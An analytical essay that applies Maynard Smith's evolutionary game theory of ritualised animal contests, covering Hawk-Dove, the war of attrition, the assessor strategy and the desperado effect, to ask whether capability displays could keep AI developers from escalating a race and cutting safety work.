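# Could Capability Displays Stop an AI Race from Escalating? Maynard Smith's Theory of Assessment Applied to AI Developers

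## What a ritualised contest is, and what would count as one between AI developers

Animals of the same species often compete for something only one of them can have, such as a territory or a mate, and many of these disputes end before either rival is seriously harmed. Biologists call a dispute a ritualised contest when the rivals settle it by displaying to each other or through a restrained trial of strength. For example, funnel-web spiders competing for a web vibrate it early in the contest, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider then leaves. John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who did most to bring game theory into the study of animal behaviour, described this case in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989). He reported that gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it win. The lead presumably does little to help the spider fight, but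 the rival detects the extra weight and leaves.

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are also rivals, and they publicly display their strength through test scores, mathematical proofs and product demonstrations. These displays might do for AI developers what shaking the web does for spiders. A developer that saw how far behind a rival it was might stop trying to catch up, and would then have less reason to rush or to drop safety work. But the same results might instead lead it to speed up.

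### The parts of a contest

Red deer make the parts of a ritualised contest easier to see, because their contests sometimes turn into fights. In the autumn rut, a stag holding a group of hinds and a challenger roar at each other, occasionally for an hour or more. If neither gives way, they walk stiffly side by side, a couple of metres apart. They lock antlers and push only if that also fails, according to Wildlife Online's *Red Deer Breeding Biology*. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* cites fieldwork by Tim Clutton-Brock and a colleague in which roaring alone settled about half of the disputes. Ritualised contests can still cause harm when they end in fights. Clutton-Brock's *The Functions of Antlers* (1982) reports that on Rhum, a Scottish island, up to 6% of the stags that take part in the rut suffer a lasting injury in any one year, and about a quarter show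 some damage, including broken antlers.

A contest is a dispute between rivals over something only one can have, and it ends when one of them gives up or loses a fight. The roaring and the parallel walk are displays. Escalation is the step from display to fighting that can injure. Fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential (RHP), is a contestant's chance of winning if the contest escalates. It differs from motivation, since a weaker animal may hold on longer because the prize is worth more to it. One display can provide evidence of both. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* treats the loudness and length of a stag's roaring as evidence of his motivation as well as his fighting ability.

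In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues (2005) played stags roars altered to suggest callers of different sizes. The stags paid more attention to the larger-sounding callers and answered them with more roars. Answering a display with a display is still part of the ritual. Likewise, if one AI company answers another's announcement with its own, the contest has not yet escalated.

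### Why armed animals hold back

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) set out to replace an older explanation of this restraint, that evolution had given animals rules for fighting because fights to the death would harm the species. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack a rival that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

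"The good of the species" cannot easily explain why animals keep to the rules, because natural selection works mostly on individuals. An animal that broke the rules and won would leave more offspring than the animals that kept them, and rule-breaking would spread. Selection between whole groups can oppose this, but Maynard Smith and Price thought it effective only in rather special circumstances. Once biologists accepted this, animal contests "ceased to illustrate a principle and became, instead, a paradox", according to *Evolution and Theory of Games*, the London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's later book.

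Their answer came from simulated contests between animals of equal strength, each following one of five rules. "Hawk" always attacked dangerously. "Mouse" never did, and fled from any opponent that attacked. "Retaliator" used harmless tactics unless its opponent attacked, then fought back. In a population almost entirely of Retaliators, none of the other four rules did better, because attackers met retaliation and an animal that retreated unhurt kept its chance of finding a mate another day. But Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that selection favours total war if an animal fights only one battle in its life and all its reproduction depends on it.

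A rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if no rare alternative can do better against it once it is common. More exactly, let E(I, J) be the average payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J). The second condition covers an alternative that does just as well as the majority while it is rare, and could otherwise become more common by chance.

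A game can have more than one ESS, so restraint can be stable without being the only stable outcome. Two critics, Gale and Eaves, showed that the five rules of 1973 also allow a stable mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", animals that attack but back down if the opponent hits back. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted this in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976) and concluded that which pattern evolves depends on where a species starts.

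The theory does not require animals to reason, and it applies in a weaker form to companies, whose managers do. Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone, so deliberate players who had reached one would have no reason to leave it. They might never reach one, however, and their payoffs are hard to measure. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, observed that payoffs are easier to compare for animals than for humans. Everything that happens to an animal can be measured by its effect on the number of offspring, while money and death have no obvious common scale. To work out whether an AI company gains by retreating, someone would have to weigh revenue and prestige against the chance of a disaster.

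### Whose theory it is

"Maynard Smith's theory of assessment" is a convenient label, but it gives him slightly too much credit. The animals in the 1973 simulation were all equally strong, so they had nothing to assess. Assessment appears only in the paper's discussion, where Maynard Smith and Price remark that harmless fighting lets each animal learn how its opponent would do in a dangerous fight, and that a clearly inferior animal will often retreat before a dangerous fight begins. Maynard Smith's 1974 paper dealt instead with displays that reveal little or nothing about who would win a fight, so that victory goes to whoever persists longer. This model is now known as the war of attrition. A footnote in that paper credits the biologist Geoffrey Parker with the study of ritualised contests that do give reliable information.

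Parker's 1974 paper proposed an "assessor rule". As Parker recalled in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* (2019), each contestant places a value V on the prize and loses fitness at a rate c during the contest, and the contestant with the lower V/c should withdraw. A strong animal loses fitness more slowly while fighting, so the rule takes account of both strength, through c, and motivation, through V.

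Maynard Smith and Parker then joined the two lines of work. They sorted the differences between rivals into three kinds: in what the prize is worth to each, in fighting ability, and in something that affects neither, such as who arrived first. Any of these can settle a contest without a fight. Maynard Smith returned to strength in the chapter *Asymmetric games* of his 1982 book, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, where contests with uncertain information about size or strength involve a phase of "assessment". The central strategy, called assessor, is to escalate if you judge yourself the stronger and otherwise to display or retreat. In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published the "sequential assessment game", in which rivals gradually learn their relative strength during the contest.

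### Rivals, prizes and displays in AI

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they release the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All of these developers want customers, investment, and the computing power and skilled staff they need to make progress. Many also hope to be the first to reach a larger goal. *To regulate or not* (2019) models such a race mathematically, with contestants trying to cross a finish line and become the leader in powerful, transformative AI.

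Rivals can share a market, as they do most markets, and a dispute over something divisible is hardly a contest in the sense used here. A decisive lead in transformative AI, if one is possible, would be a proper contest prize. But it is also the prize for which retreat looks least attractive, because there may be no second chance to win one.

A capability display publicly shows what a developer's AI can do. It can be a score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), a solved problem, or a product demonstration.

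| Part of the contest | Between red deer stags | Between AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | A group of hinds | The lead in powerful AI, with the business that comes with it |
| Fighting ability | Chance of winning a clash of antlers | Capacity to win the race: computing power, money, staff, methods |
| Display | Roaring, parallel walking | Capability displays |
| Escalation | Locking antlers | Spending more, moving faster or cutting safety work to beat a rival |
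| Cost of escalation | Injury, exhaustion | Wasted money, and accidents that may also harm outsiders |
| Retreat | Leaving, with a chance to try elsewhere | Slowing down, or turning to a different product |

The row on costs is the weakest. A stag that escalates can wound his opponent, and fear of injury is much of the reason the other stag judges his chances realistically. A developer that doubles its spending does not injure its rival in any comparable way. It makes the race more expensive for both, which is closer to a war of attrition than to a fight between stags. In *To regulate or not*, careless development is faster and cheaper but can end in disaster for the careless developer, so part of the danger of escalating comes from the technology and would exist even if the rival did nothing.

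There seems to be no published work that applies the assessor strategy or the idea of fighting ability to AI developers, though some comes close. *To regulate or not* uses evolutionary game theory to study the choice between safe and unsafe development. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) is about developers signalling good intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how a state about to gain a decisive advantage could convince another state that it would not abuse that advantage. None of these papers covers a rival who assesses the leader's strength and backs off. A comparison between animals and AI developers therefore has to start from the animal theory and then draw on evidence about AI companies that people collected for other reasons.

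### What would count, and what has to be true

A developer that slows down has not necessarily taken part in a ritualised contest, since it may have run out of money or chips. Even in animals, a peaceful ending does not prove that either side assessed the other's strength. Male swallowtail butterflies in California hold hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer retreats when the resident challenges him. In an unpublished experiment that Maynard Smith and Parker describe, a researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both there at once. They fought a long and damaging contest. Apparently each had been treating himself as the owner, which suggests that ownership rather than strength normally prevented fights. A company that stays out of a market because another is already established there may also be responding to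 ownership rather than strength.

In a clear case of assessment between AI developers, one developer would show what its AI can do, a second would conclude from this that it is weaker, and the second would therefore spend less, slow down, or keep safety work that it would otherwise have cut. Displays would have this effect regularly only if five conditions held.

1. Strength differs, and the rivals can see the difference. Maynard Smith and Parker expected escalation where rivals have no difference to go by, and also where they perceive it badly, since both may then believe they are ahead. The information has to be current as well. Clutton-Brock doubted that stags judge each other by their antlers, partly because antlers stay the same size while a stag's condition declines during the rut; roaring changes with his condition. An old benchmark score is more like an antler than a roar.

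2. Displays are honest. If weak contestants can bluff and nobody can tell, bluffing spreads. Selection then favours animals that see through it, which limits the practice without always ending it.

3. Displaying is much cheaper than fighting. Where a display takes most of the effort that the race itself would take, the developer has already escalated by the time it has anything to show.

4. The weaker side does better by retreating than by carrying on. Maynard Smith and Parker expected more escalation where the loser of a territory has little chance of finding another. They were not sure that nature bears this out. Male red grouse that fail to get a territory usually die over the winter, and aggression carries no obvious risk of injury, so it was unclear to them why grouse do not become ever more aggressive.

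5. Retreat ends the contest. In the 1973 model it does so by definition, because there are only two contestants and one has left. Real rivals can come back, and there may be others waiting. In the 2009 rut on Rhum a long-dominant stag called Percy lost to a younger one called Cassius, and many other stags then came forward to challenge the winner. Cassius fought every one of them in little more than an hour, by Wildlife Online's account. With several companies in the AI race, a leader could likewise see one rival drop out and still face the rest.

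## How assessing a rival can settle a contest without a fight

Whether a weaker contestant does better by retreating depends on the value of the prize, the harm from losing a fight and how reliably the stronger side wins. The theory starts with equally strong rivals, who have no difference in strength to assess. The amount of fighting expected between them is a baseline for estimating how much fighting assessment could prevent.

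### Rivals of equal strength

In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, each contestant can either escalate, fighting until it is injured or its opponent retreats, or display, retreating if its opponent escalates. An animal that always escalates is called a Hawk and one that always displays is called a Dove, which gives the Hawk-Dove game its name. Winning adds V to a contestant's payoff, and a serious injury subtracts D.

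V measures only the difference that winning makes. Maynard Smith used the example of two birds that want to nest in an area too small for both. The loser will breed somewhere else, probably less well, so V is the breeding success a bird can expect in the contested area minus what it can expect elsewhere.

The payoffs go to the animal named on the left:

| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
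|---|---|---|
| Escalate | (V − D)/2 | V |
| Display | 0 | V/2 |

When two animals both escalate, each is as likely to win as to be injured, so each can expect (V − D)/2. If both display instead, each still wins half the time and neither is injured.

Suppose that an injury costs more than the prize is worth. In a population of Doves, a Hawk would win every contest and earn V, where the Doves earn V/2. In a population of Hawks everyone would earn (V − D)/2, which is negative, and a Dove would do better with 0. So neither type can keep the other out. The population settles down when escalating and displaying pay the same. If P is the probability that an animal escalates, that happens when

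P(V − D)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2,

which gives P = V/D. An animal that escalated at some other rate, P′, would earn just as much against this population, so the second part of the definition of an ESS has to decide. Against animals that play P′, the V/D rule earns more than they earn against each other, by D(P − P′)²/2. That is positive whenever the two rates differ, so escalating at the rate V/D is an ESS.

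With V = 10 and D = 20, for example, each animal escalates half the time and a quarter of all contests turn into fights. The average payoff is 2.5, half of what the animals would get if none of them escalated.

If the prize is worth more than the loss from injury, however, constant escalation is the ESS. With V = 100 and D = 20, a Hawk earns 40 against a Hawk and 100 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 50 against a Dove, so escalating is better whatever the opponent does. Everyone then earns 40, less than the 50 each would earn if all played Dove.

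Fights can also escalate gradually. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, each animal chooses the greatest risk of injury it will accept, and the one that accepts less gives way first if neither has been injured by then. When D exceeds V, the stable population is again a mixture, and its members accept an average risk of V/(V + D), which is a third when V = 10 and D = 20. When V exceeds D, they all escalate to the limit.

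For AI developers, V would be the value of leading minus the value of whatever a developer could do instead, and D would be the further loss, much of it money, from racing hard and failing. A developer that values the lead far more than the money is like the animals with V = 100. In this model, it would race every time if it couldn't tell who was stronger.

### Outlasting a rival

Some contests carry no risk of injury, and the rivals try to outlast each other. In such a contest, called a war of attrition, each rival chooses only how much time and energy to spend before giving up. Both spend the same amount, because the contest stops as soon as the less persistent one leaves.

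No fixed limit is stable. If every animal gave up at a cost of 3 in a contest for a prize of 10, one that held on until 3.1 would win every time. That argument pushes the limit upwards, but once it passes V/2 the average payoff is negative, and an animal that leaves at once does better. Maynard Smith showed that the stable population varies, with limits x spread according to the exponential distribution

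p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V).

Animals produce this pattern if they give up at a constant rate of 1/V for each unit of cost. If one of them holds on for a small extra cost δ, its rival has a δ/V chance of quitting in that interval. The prize is worth V, so the expected gain is δ, equal to the extra cost, and the animal can't do better by leaving earlier or later. With V = 10, about 37% of contestants would bear a cost of more than 10, the value of the prize, if they had to. On average, contestants gain nothing from competing.

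Male dung flies waiting for females at cow pats come close to this. Females arrive less and less often as a pat goes stale, and the males leave at a roughly constant rate. Maynard Smith and Parker reported that males that left early mated about as successfully as those that left late.

A contestant in this game gains nothing by revealing how long it will last. If animals settled contests by comparing announcements, each would announce that it would go on forever. If the announcements had to be true, an opponent could ignore the high ones and outlast anyone who announced a low one. Maynard Smith therefore expected animals to display at constant intensity until they quit. Some support came from a study of Siamese fighting fish, in which the eventual winner and loser behaved almost alike until near the end. An AI company that announces it will stay in the race no matter what has the same problem,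 since a company planning to leave next year could announce the same thing.

### Adding the assessor

Now suppose one contestant is stronger, and both can see which one before they start. (In other cases, rivals may find out during the fight.) If the contest escalates, the stronger one wins with probability x, between 0.5 and 1. Assessors escalate only when they are stronger, and otherwise behave like Doves.

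When two assessors meet, the weaker one leaves and neither is hurt. An animal that is the stronger in half of its contests therefore gains V in those contests and 0 in the rest, an average of V/2.

A Hawk among assessors does equally well in the contests where it is stronger, because the assessor retreats. Where it is weaker, the assessor escalates too and there is a fight. The Hawk wins V with probability 1 − x and suffers D with probability x. Over all its contests it earns

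V/2 + ½[(1 − x)V − xD].

The assessor does better than this if the part in square brackets is negative, that is, if xD > (1 − x)V, or

x > V/(V + D).

Doves cannot invade a population of assessors. A Dove splits the resource when it is stronger than its opponent and gets nothing when it is weaker, so it earns only V/4 on average.

The two sets of numbers used earlier give very different thresholds:

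| | V = 10, D = 20 | V = 100, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff without assessment | 2.5 | 40 |
| Average payoff among assessors | 5 | 50 |
| A Hawk's payoff among assessors if x = 0.7 | −0.5 | 58 |
| A Hawk's payoff among assessors if x = 0.9 | −3.5 | 46 |
| Value of x above which assessors resist Hawks | 0.33 | 0.83 |

When V is 10, the threshold is below 0.5, and x is never below 0.5, so any visible difference in strength is enough to settle the contest without a fight. When V is 100, the stronger animal must have more than a five-in-six chance of winning. Otherwise the weaker one gains by fighting, even though it knows it will probably lose.

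Assessment therefore has to be very accurate when the prize is large. If leading in AI were worth 99 times what a developer stood to lose by racing and failing, the threshold would be 0.99, and a follower with a 2% chance of overtaking would still do better to race. A benchmark lead would give the follower a reason to stop only if it almost always predicted the eventual winner. It seems doubtful that any current capability display is nearly that reliable.

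### What it costs to find out

Assessment has been free so far. Geritz (2016), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, a set of course exercises, adds a fee γ that an assessor pays in every contest, and asks whether assessing is then still worthwhile. Assessors now earn V/2 − γ against each other. They still do better than a Hawk if

γ < ½[xD − (1 − x)V],

and better than a Dove if γ < V/4.

Suppose the stronger side wins nine fights in ten. With V = 10 and D = 20, assessing is worthwhile up to a fee of 2.5, a quarter of the prize. Above that, playing Dove does better. With V = 100 and D = 20, the limit is only 4, above which playing Hawk does better. Even if the stronger side always won, this second limit would be 10, half the loss from an injury. A larger prize doesn't raise it, because assessors benefit from comparing strength by avoiding injury in hopeless fights.

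Delay is another drawback of assessment. *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks* (Dubois, 2024) models contests in which an animal that stops to size up its opponent gives an opponent that doesn't stop time to start eating. If a is the quantity eaten in that time and c is the harm from a fight, a weaker Hawk, which fights without assessing, ends up with a − c against an assessor. A weaker assessor that meets another assessor ends up with nothing. So when a exceeds c, the weaker animal does better against an assessor by eating what it can and then losing the fight. An AI developer that slowed down to find out how it compared with its rivals could similarly lose ground to one that kept going.

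### When rivals disagree about who is stronger

In these calculations, assessors avoid fights because the two rivals agree about which is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled disagreement using large and small animals that are equally common. Each contestant judges its opponent to be smaller, equal or larger, and is right with probability P. It may mistake an unequal opponent for an equal one, or an equal opponent for an unequal one, but it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one or the reverse.

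In a model where judgements of size are wrong a third of the time and a large animal always beats a small one, escalating against opponents that seem smaller and retreating from those that seem larger is stable for values of D/V from about 0.21 to 18. Against an opponent that seems equal, an animal does best to escalate always if D is less than V, sometimes if D is between V and about 2.7 times V, and never if D is higher.

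With the earlier values of V = 10 and D = 20, an animal in this model escalates against one in five of the opponents it judges to be its equals. About 7% of contests become fights, compared with 25% when nobody assesses, so poor information brings back some fighting but assessment still prevents most of it. If V is 100 instead, D/V is 0.2, just below the range in which assessment is stable. A smaller animal never beats a larger one in this version of the model, but animals would start to escalate even against opponents that seemed larger, because their judgement might be wrong.

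Maynard Smith and Parker separate two kinds of uncertainty. Rivals may misread a cue, such as the relative size of their horns, or they may read it correctly when it is a poor guide to who would win. Misreading leads to fights, but a cue that both sides read correctly can settle a contest even if it is a poor guide, provided that injury is serious enough compared with the prize. Even ownership can serve as such a cue, as it seems to among swallowtail butterflies. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that visible differences between rivals usually settle contests without much escalation.

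AI developers could have both problems even if none of them bluffs. They might all accept a benchmark ranking as accurate but have little idea whether the top company will still lead in two years. If each knows more about its own unreleased work than about its rivals', two developers may each believe they are ahead of the other.

### When the weaker side is the one that stays

The same model can have a second equilibrium, in which the stronger animal always retreats and the weaker one always escalates. A stronger animal that escalated would meet an opponent ready to fight, and would earn xV − (1 − x)D on average. This is a loss if D/V > x/(1 − x), so the stronger animal does better to retreat. Maynard Smith and Parker called this equilibrium "paradoxical" and the ordinary one, where the weaker animal retreats, "common-sense". With V = 10 and D = 20, both are stable as long as the stronger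 animal wins fewer than two fights in three.

They doubted that paradoxical equilibria occur in nature. Wherever one is possible, the common-sense equilibrium is too, and a population is more likely to reach that one. In a related model where rivals differ in what they stand to gain, a population that began by ignoring the difference could evolve the common-sense rule but not the paradoxical one. In contests over strength, large prizes also rule out the paradoxical equilibrium, because x/(1 − x) is never less than 1 and so the equilibrium requires D to exceed V. In this model, a leading AI developer that thinks the prize is enormous has no reason to step aside for a weaker rival that threatens to fight.

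Parker and Rubenstein (1981) argued in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that occasional mistakes eliminate the paradox. At the paradoxical equilibrium, the weaker animals win because they would fight hard if challenged. But no animal challenges them, so their readiness to fight is not under natural selection and can drift. Once a few animals break the convention by mistake, real fights occur, selection adjusts how hard each side is prepared to fight, and only the common-sense equilibrium survives.

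They focused mainly on contests where the rivals differ both in how much they value the prize and in how fast they lose by continuing. They found that the only evolutionarily stable strategy in these contests is Parker's earlier assessor rule, by which the contestant with the lower ratio of value to rate of loss withdraws. Suppose A values the prize at 20 and loses 6 a day, while B values it at 10 and loses 2 a day. A's ratio is 3.3 and B's is 5, so A should withdraw even though it values the prize twice as much.

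A capability display is evidence about only part of such a ratio. It may show that a company has good methods and plenty of computing power, but it gives a rival little idea of how long the company's investors will put up with losses or how much its managers believe the lead is worth. Under the rule, a developer with weaker models might be the one that should stay in the contest, if its funding is cheap and it values the prize highly.

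The rule is also no longer the only solution if the rivals can't tell who has the higher ratio. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) assumed that each contestant knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to its opponent, and that contestants belong to two groups that look different, perhaps in colour or age. They found a continuum of equilibria. The two groups behave alike in one of these, but in the others one group is aggressive and the other gives way sooner, and the difference between them can be almost arbitrarily large.

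For example, if values in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a member of the passive group that values the prize at 0.9 gives up at the same moment as a member of the aggressive group that values it at 0.5. The groups differ only in what each expects of the other. Nalebuff and Riley point out that two firms racing for a patent, each with private research costs, are in much the same position and also have a continuum of equilibria. If this is true of AI developers, a follower might drop out because everyone expects it to, or stay in because everyone expects the leader to drop out. We could learn little from either outcome about which developer was stronger.

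If there is even a small probability that a contestant will never give up, only one equilibrium remains. When the two groups have the same spread of values, they behave alike in that equilibrium. Some AI companies have founders who might never give up, but nobody has shown that this result holds for them.

### When the weaker side has nothing to lose

All these models treat V and D as fixed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. Grafen's main case was a population in which intruders always give way to territory owners. Because nobody challenges an owner, whoever wins a territory keeps it for a long time, which makes winning more valuable. An intruder that retreats can hope only to find an empty territory. If there are hardly any, it will probably never breed, so dying in a fight would be not much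 worse. The intruder has, in Grafen's words, "nothing to lose and much to gain". Widespread respect for owners therefore raises V and lowers D, which gives intruders more reason to fight.

The better an animal's prospects after retreating, the lower the assessor's threshold for retreat. Suppose a territory is worth 12 offspring, losing a fight means death, and an animal that retreats can expect r offspring later. Then V is 12 − r and D is r, so the threshold V/(V + D) is (12 − r)/12. If r is 8, retreat makes sense when the stronger side would win at least a third of the fights, and it always would, because the stronger side wins more than half. If r is 1, the stronger side would have to win 92% of them. If r is 0, retreat makes sense only when defeat is certain.

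Grafen called this the desperado effect. It arises when territories last, animals need one to breed, and few become vacant. It applies to strength as well as to ownership. If adult size is fixed and only the winners of fights breed, the smallest animal in a population that respects size will lose every contest, so it has no reason to give way to larger rivals. Grafen calls a difference between rivals divisive if respecting it would leave some animals on the losing side for life. Owners would then have to fight for their territories, because showing an intruder that it would very probably lose would not make it leave.

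Age is an exception. A young animal that gives way to older ones will benefit from the same rule if it survives to old age. A rule that favoured the young would fail, since an old animal that gave way would have no later chance to benefit. Male speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, also avoid the problem, because the patches soon disappear and new ones form. A male without a patch now may well have one in two hours. According to Grafen, animals can generally settle contests by ownership only where the outcome of a single contest doesn't matter very much.

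How an AI developer that expects to be permanently behind responds to a leader's displays depends on whether the race resembles a contest over a territory or over a patch of sunlight. If the first company to reach transformative AI will keep its advantage and leave the others with little, a follower is a desperado, with little to lose by racing on. Stronger displays by the leader would not make it retreat unless they showed that it had practically no chance. They might even make matters worse by convincing it that this was its last opportunity. If the lead instead passes from one company to another every year or so, a follower has future chances to protect and can concede one round.

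Such a follower's behaviour would be easy to misread. Grafen suggests that many intruders that seem to give way are only looking for an empty territory or a weak owner, and will fight seriously once they have found one. A developer that drops one product after a rival's announcement could likewise be choosing where to compete.

Desperation does not always lead animals to fight, however. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) built a model in which the payoffs change as behaviour does. Animals without territories can challenge owners or wait for one to die, and a fight may kill the loser. When many challengers fight, many die, which leaves fewer competitors for each vacancy and makes waiting more attractive. Kokko and colleagues started with a population in which everyone always fought and simulated its evolution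 under 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates of meeting owners. In 592 cases, intruders came to respect owners always or sometimes. In 398, everyone kept fighting, and in only 10 the population reached the paradoxical outcome where owners give way to intruders.

Differences in strength made intruders somewhat more careful. In one example, they challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23% when a strong animal always beat a weak one. Constant fighting was most likely to persist where animals without territories died young, vacancies were rare and fights seldom killed. If the same applies to AI developers, a follower that is running out of money would be more dangerous than one with secure funding, which could wait for others to exhaust themselves even if it expected to stay behind for years.

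### Small animals that attack

A weaker animal may have good reason to fight even when it is not desperate. Biologists have seen smaller animals start fights with larger ones in a number of species, and some have attributed this to the smaller animal overestimating its chances. Morrell, Lindström and Ruxton (2005), in *Why are small males aggressive?*, argue that starting such a fight can benefit an animal that judges its chances correctly.

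The longer version of their model, in Morrell (2004), in *Ownership Conflicts and Their Resolution*, gives the smaller animal a probability p of winning, which is less than a half. If it retreats, it has a probability F of finding something equally valuable that nobody else is claiming. A fight costs each side c, and an animal that an opponent attacks while it is retreating pays a smaller cost β. Faced with a larger opponent that attacks, the smaller animal should attack too if pV − c > FV − β, or

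F < p − (c − β)/V.

Suppose the smaller animal has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 1, with a fighting cost of 0.1 and a retreating cost of 0.05. It should fight if its chance of finding an equivalent prize elsewhere is below 25%. As the prize grows, the costs matter less, and the condition approaches F < p, where F is the animal's chance of finding an equivalent prize elsewhere and p is its chance of winning this one.

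The same model allows other outcomes. If alternatives to the prize are plentiful, there is a stable equilibrium in which the smaller animal displays and gets the prize, while the larger one leaves because it can easily find something else. The usual outcome, in which the smaller animal retreats, is also always stable under those conditions. For some values, no outcome is stable and behavior cycles. The smaller animal retreats, the larger one switches to displaying, the smaller one then attacks, the larger one attacks back, and the smaller one retreats again.

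The evidence only partly fits. Morrell found few signs of desperados in the wild. Among red-winged blackbirds and one species of *Anolis* lizard, fighting for a territory seems to be more harmful than waiting for a vacancy, and aggressive takeovers are rare. Some of the aggression in experiments may arise because the animals are in a tank and can't get away. In one South American cichlid fish, when the loser could leave the arena, fights were shorter and none escalated.

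Small size can also go with aggression that depends little on the opponent. Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong (2012), in *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, put intruders near male desert gobies that were guarding nests. The smaller guards attacked sooner and more fiercely than the larger ones. The intruder's size made no difference, so the smaller guards weren't responding to displays of strength.

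The comparison between p and F suggests that, for a developer that expects to stay behind, the alternatives to competing matter as well as the leader's display. The display may lower the follower's estimate of its own chances, but even poor chances may be worth taking if it has nothing else to do that would be nearly as valuable. Good alternatives make those chances less worth taking, and they need not be at the frontier. In Dubois's model, weak animals usually do best when most of the opponents they meet are as weak as they are, which suggests that they could gain by avoiding the strong. An AI company might similarly give up on the largest models and sell small, cheap ones, where it competes with its equals. It would be more likely to do so if it expected to earn enough there to stay in business.

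## Assessment during a contest, and what animals turn out to do

Most animals can't tell in advance who is stronger and have to find out during the contest, which takes time and energy. Enquist and Leimar's sequential assessment game models how they might do this. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, compare the process to estimating an average in statistics. Each exchange of displays or blows is a sample with some error, and more samples give a better estimate.

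### Estimating a rival's strength round by round

In each round of this model, an animal displays or fights, and loses some fitness by doing so. It also gets an estimate, with random error, of its own strength minus its rival's. It averages this estimate with all the earlier ones and gives up if the average is below a threshold. Otherwise it starts another round.

The threshold rises as the animal takes more readings. A single reading could easily be wrong, so an animal should leave after one round only if the reading was very bad. An average of ten readings is much more reliable, so even a slightly negative average may be reason enough to leave.

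In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) simulated a simpler version, in which each animal adds up its readings and leaves when the total falls to a fixed negative level. If that level is −3, the animal leaves when its average reading after n rounds is −3/n or lower, so the threshold is −3 after one round, −1 after three and −0.3 after ten.

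Suppose an animal using this rule meets two rivals in separate contests. One is stronger than it by 1.5 and the other by 0.2, and the random errors are the same in both contests.

| Round | Threshold for leaving | Average so far, rival stronger by 1.5 | Average so far, rival stronger by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | −1.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −1.75 (leaves) | −0.45 |
| 3 | −1.00 | | −0.30 |
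| 5 | −0.60 | | −0.24 |
| 8 | −0.38 | | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.30 | | −0.32 (leaves) |

The animal gives way to the much stronger rival after two rounds, but needs ten to find out that the slightly stronger rival is also stronger than it is. After the first round against the slightly stronger rival, it even seems to be ahead. The stronger animal also gets misleading readings, so it can give up by mistake. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the value Franz and colleagues used, the chance of this is at most 30% when its advantage is 0.2, and at most about 1 in 8,000 when its advantage is 1.5.

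Franz and colleagues also made fighting more harmful to the weaker side. In each round, an animal loses e raised to the power of its rival's strength minus its own, so equals lose 1 unit each. In the example, the weaker animal loses about 9 units in the short contest with the much stronger rival and 12 in the long contest with the slightly stronger one. Its rivals' losses differ far more, from less than half a unit in total for the much stronger rival to about 8 for the slightly stronger one. In this example, at least, the stronger animal loses the least when the gap in strength is obvious.

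Contests should therefore last longest between near equals. Behaviour that takes little energy and carries little risk of injury should also come before more demanding or dangerous behaviour, because rivals usually learn more from the latter, and only closely matched rivals need the extra information. Franz and colleagues ran their simulation for 5,000 generations with prizes worth from 1 to 10. As the prize grew, the animals that competed for dominance evolved to need more evidence before leaving, so fights lasted longer and the stronger side won more reliably. When the prize was small, it was also stable for two animals to take turns, each ready to fight after losing and unwilling to fight after winning.

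If each new model release is a round in a contest between AI developers, two developers of similar strength would need many releases to find out which was ahead, and would spend heavily on each. A very large prize would make them want more evidence before giving up. Displays should work better on a developer that is far behind.

### When animals fight to the death

Grafen's desperados fight on because they have little to lose. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar extended their model so that a fight could end in death as well as retreat. The result depended largely on the value of the prize relative to the value of an animal's future. When the prize is worth more than the future, unrelated animals can evolve to fight until one of them dies. Kinship makes this less likely, but fatal fighting can still evolve when the future is worth less than (1 − r) times the prize,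 where r is the relatedness of the two rivals. For full siblings, r is one half, so the future must be worth less than half the prize.

Honeybee queens are an extreme case because only one can inherit the colony. A newly emerged queen that loses has no future to protect, so the queens fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and Leimar and McNamara report more severe injuries where fewer females emerge. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are hard to find. Researchers fitted a version of the sequential assessment game to these contests, and it accounted well for whether they ended in lethal injury or retreat.

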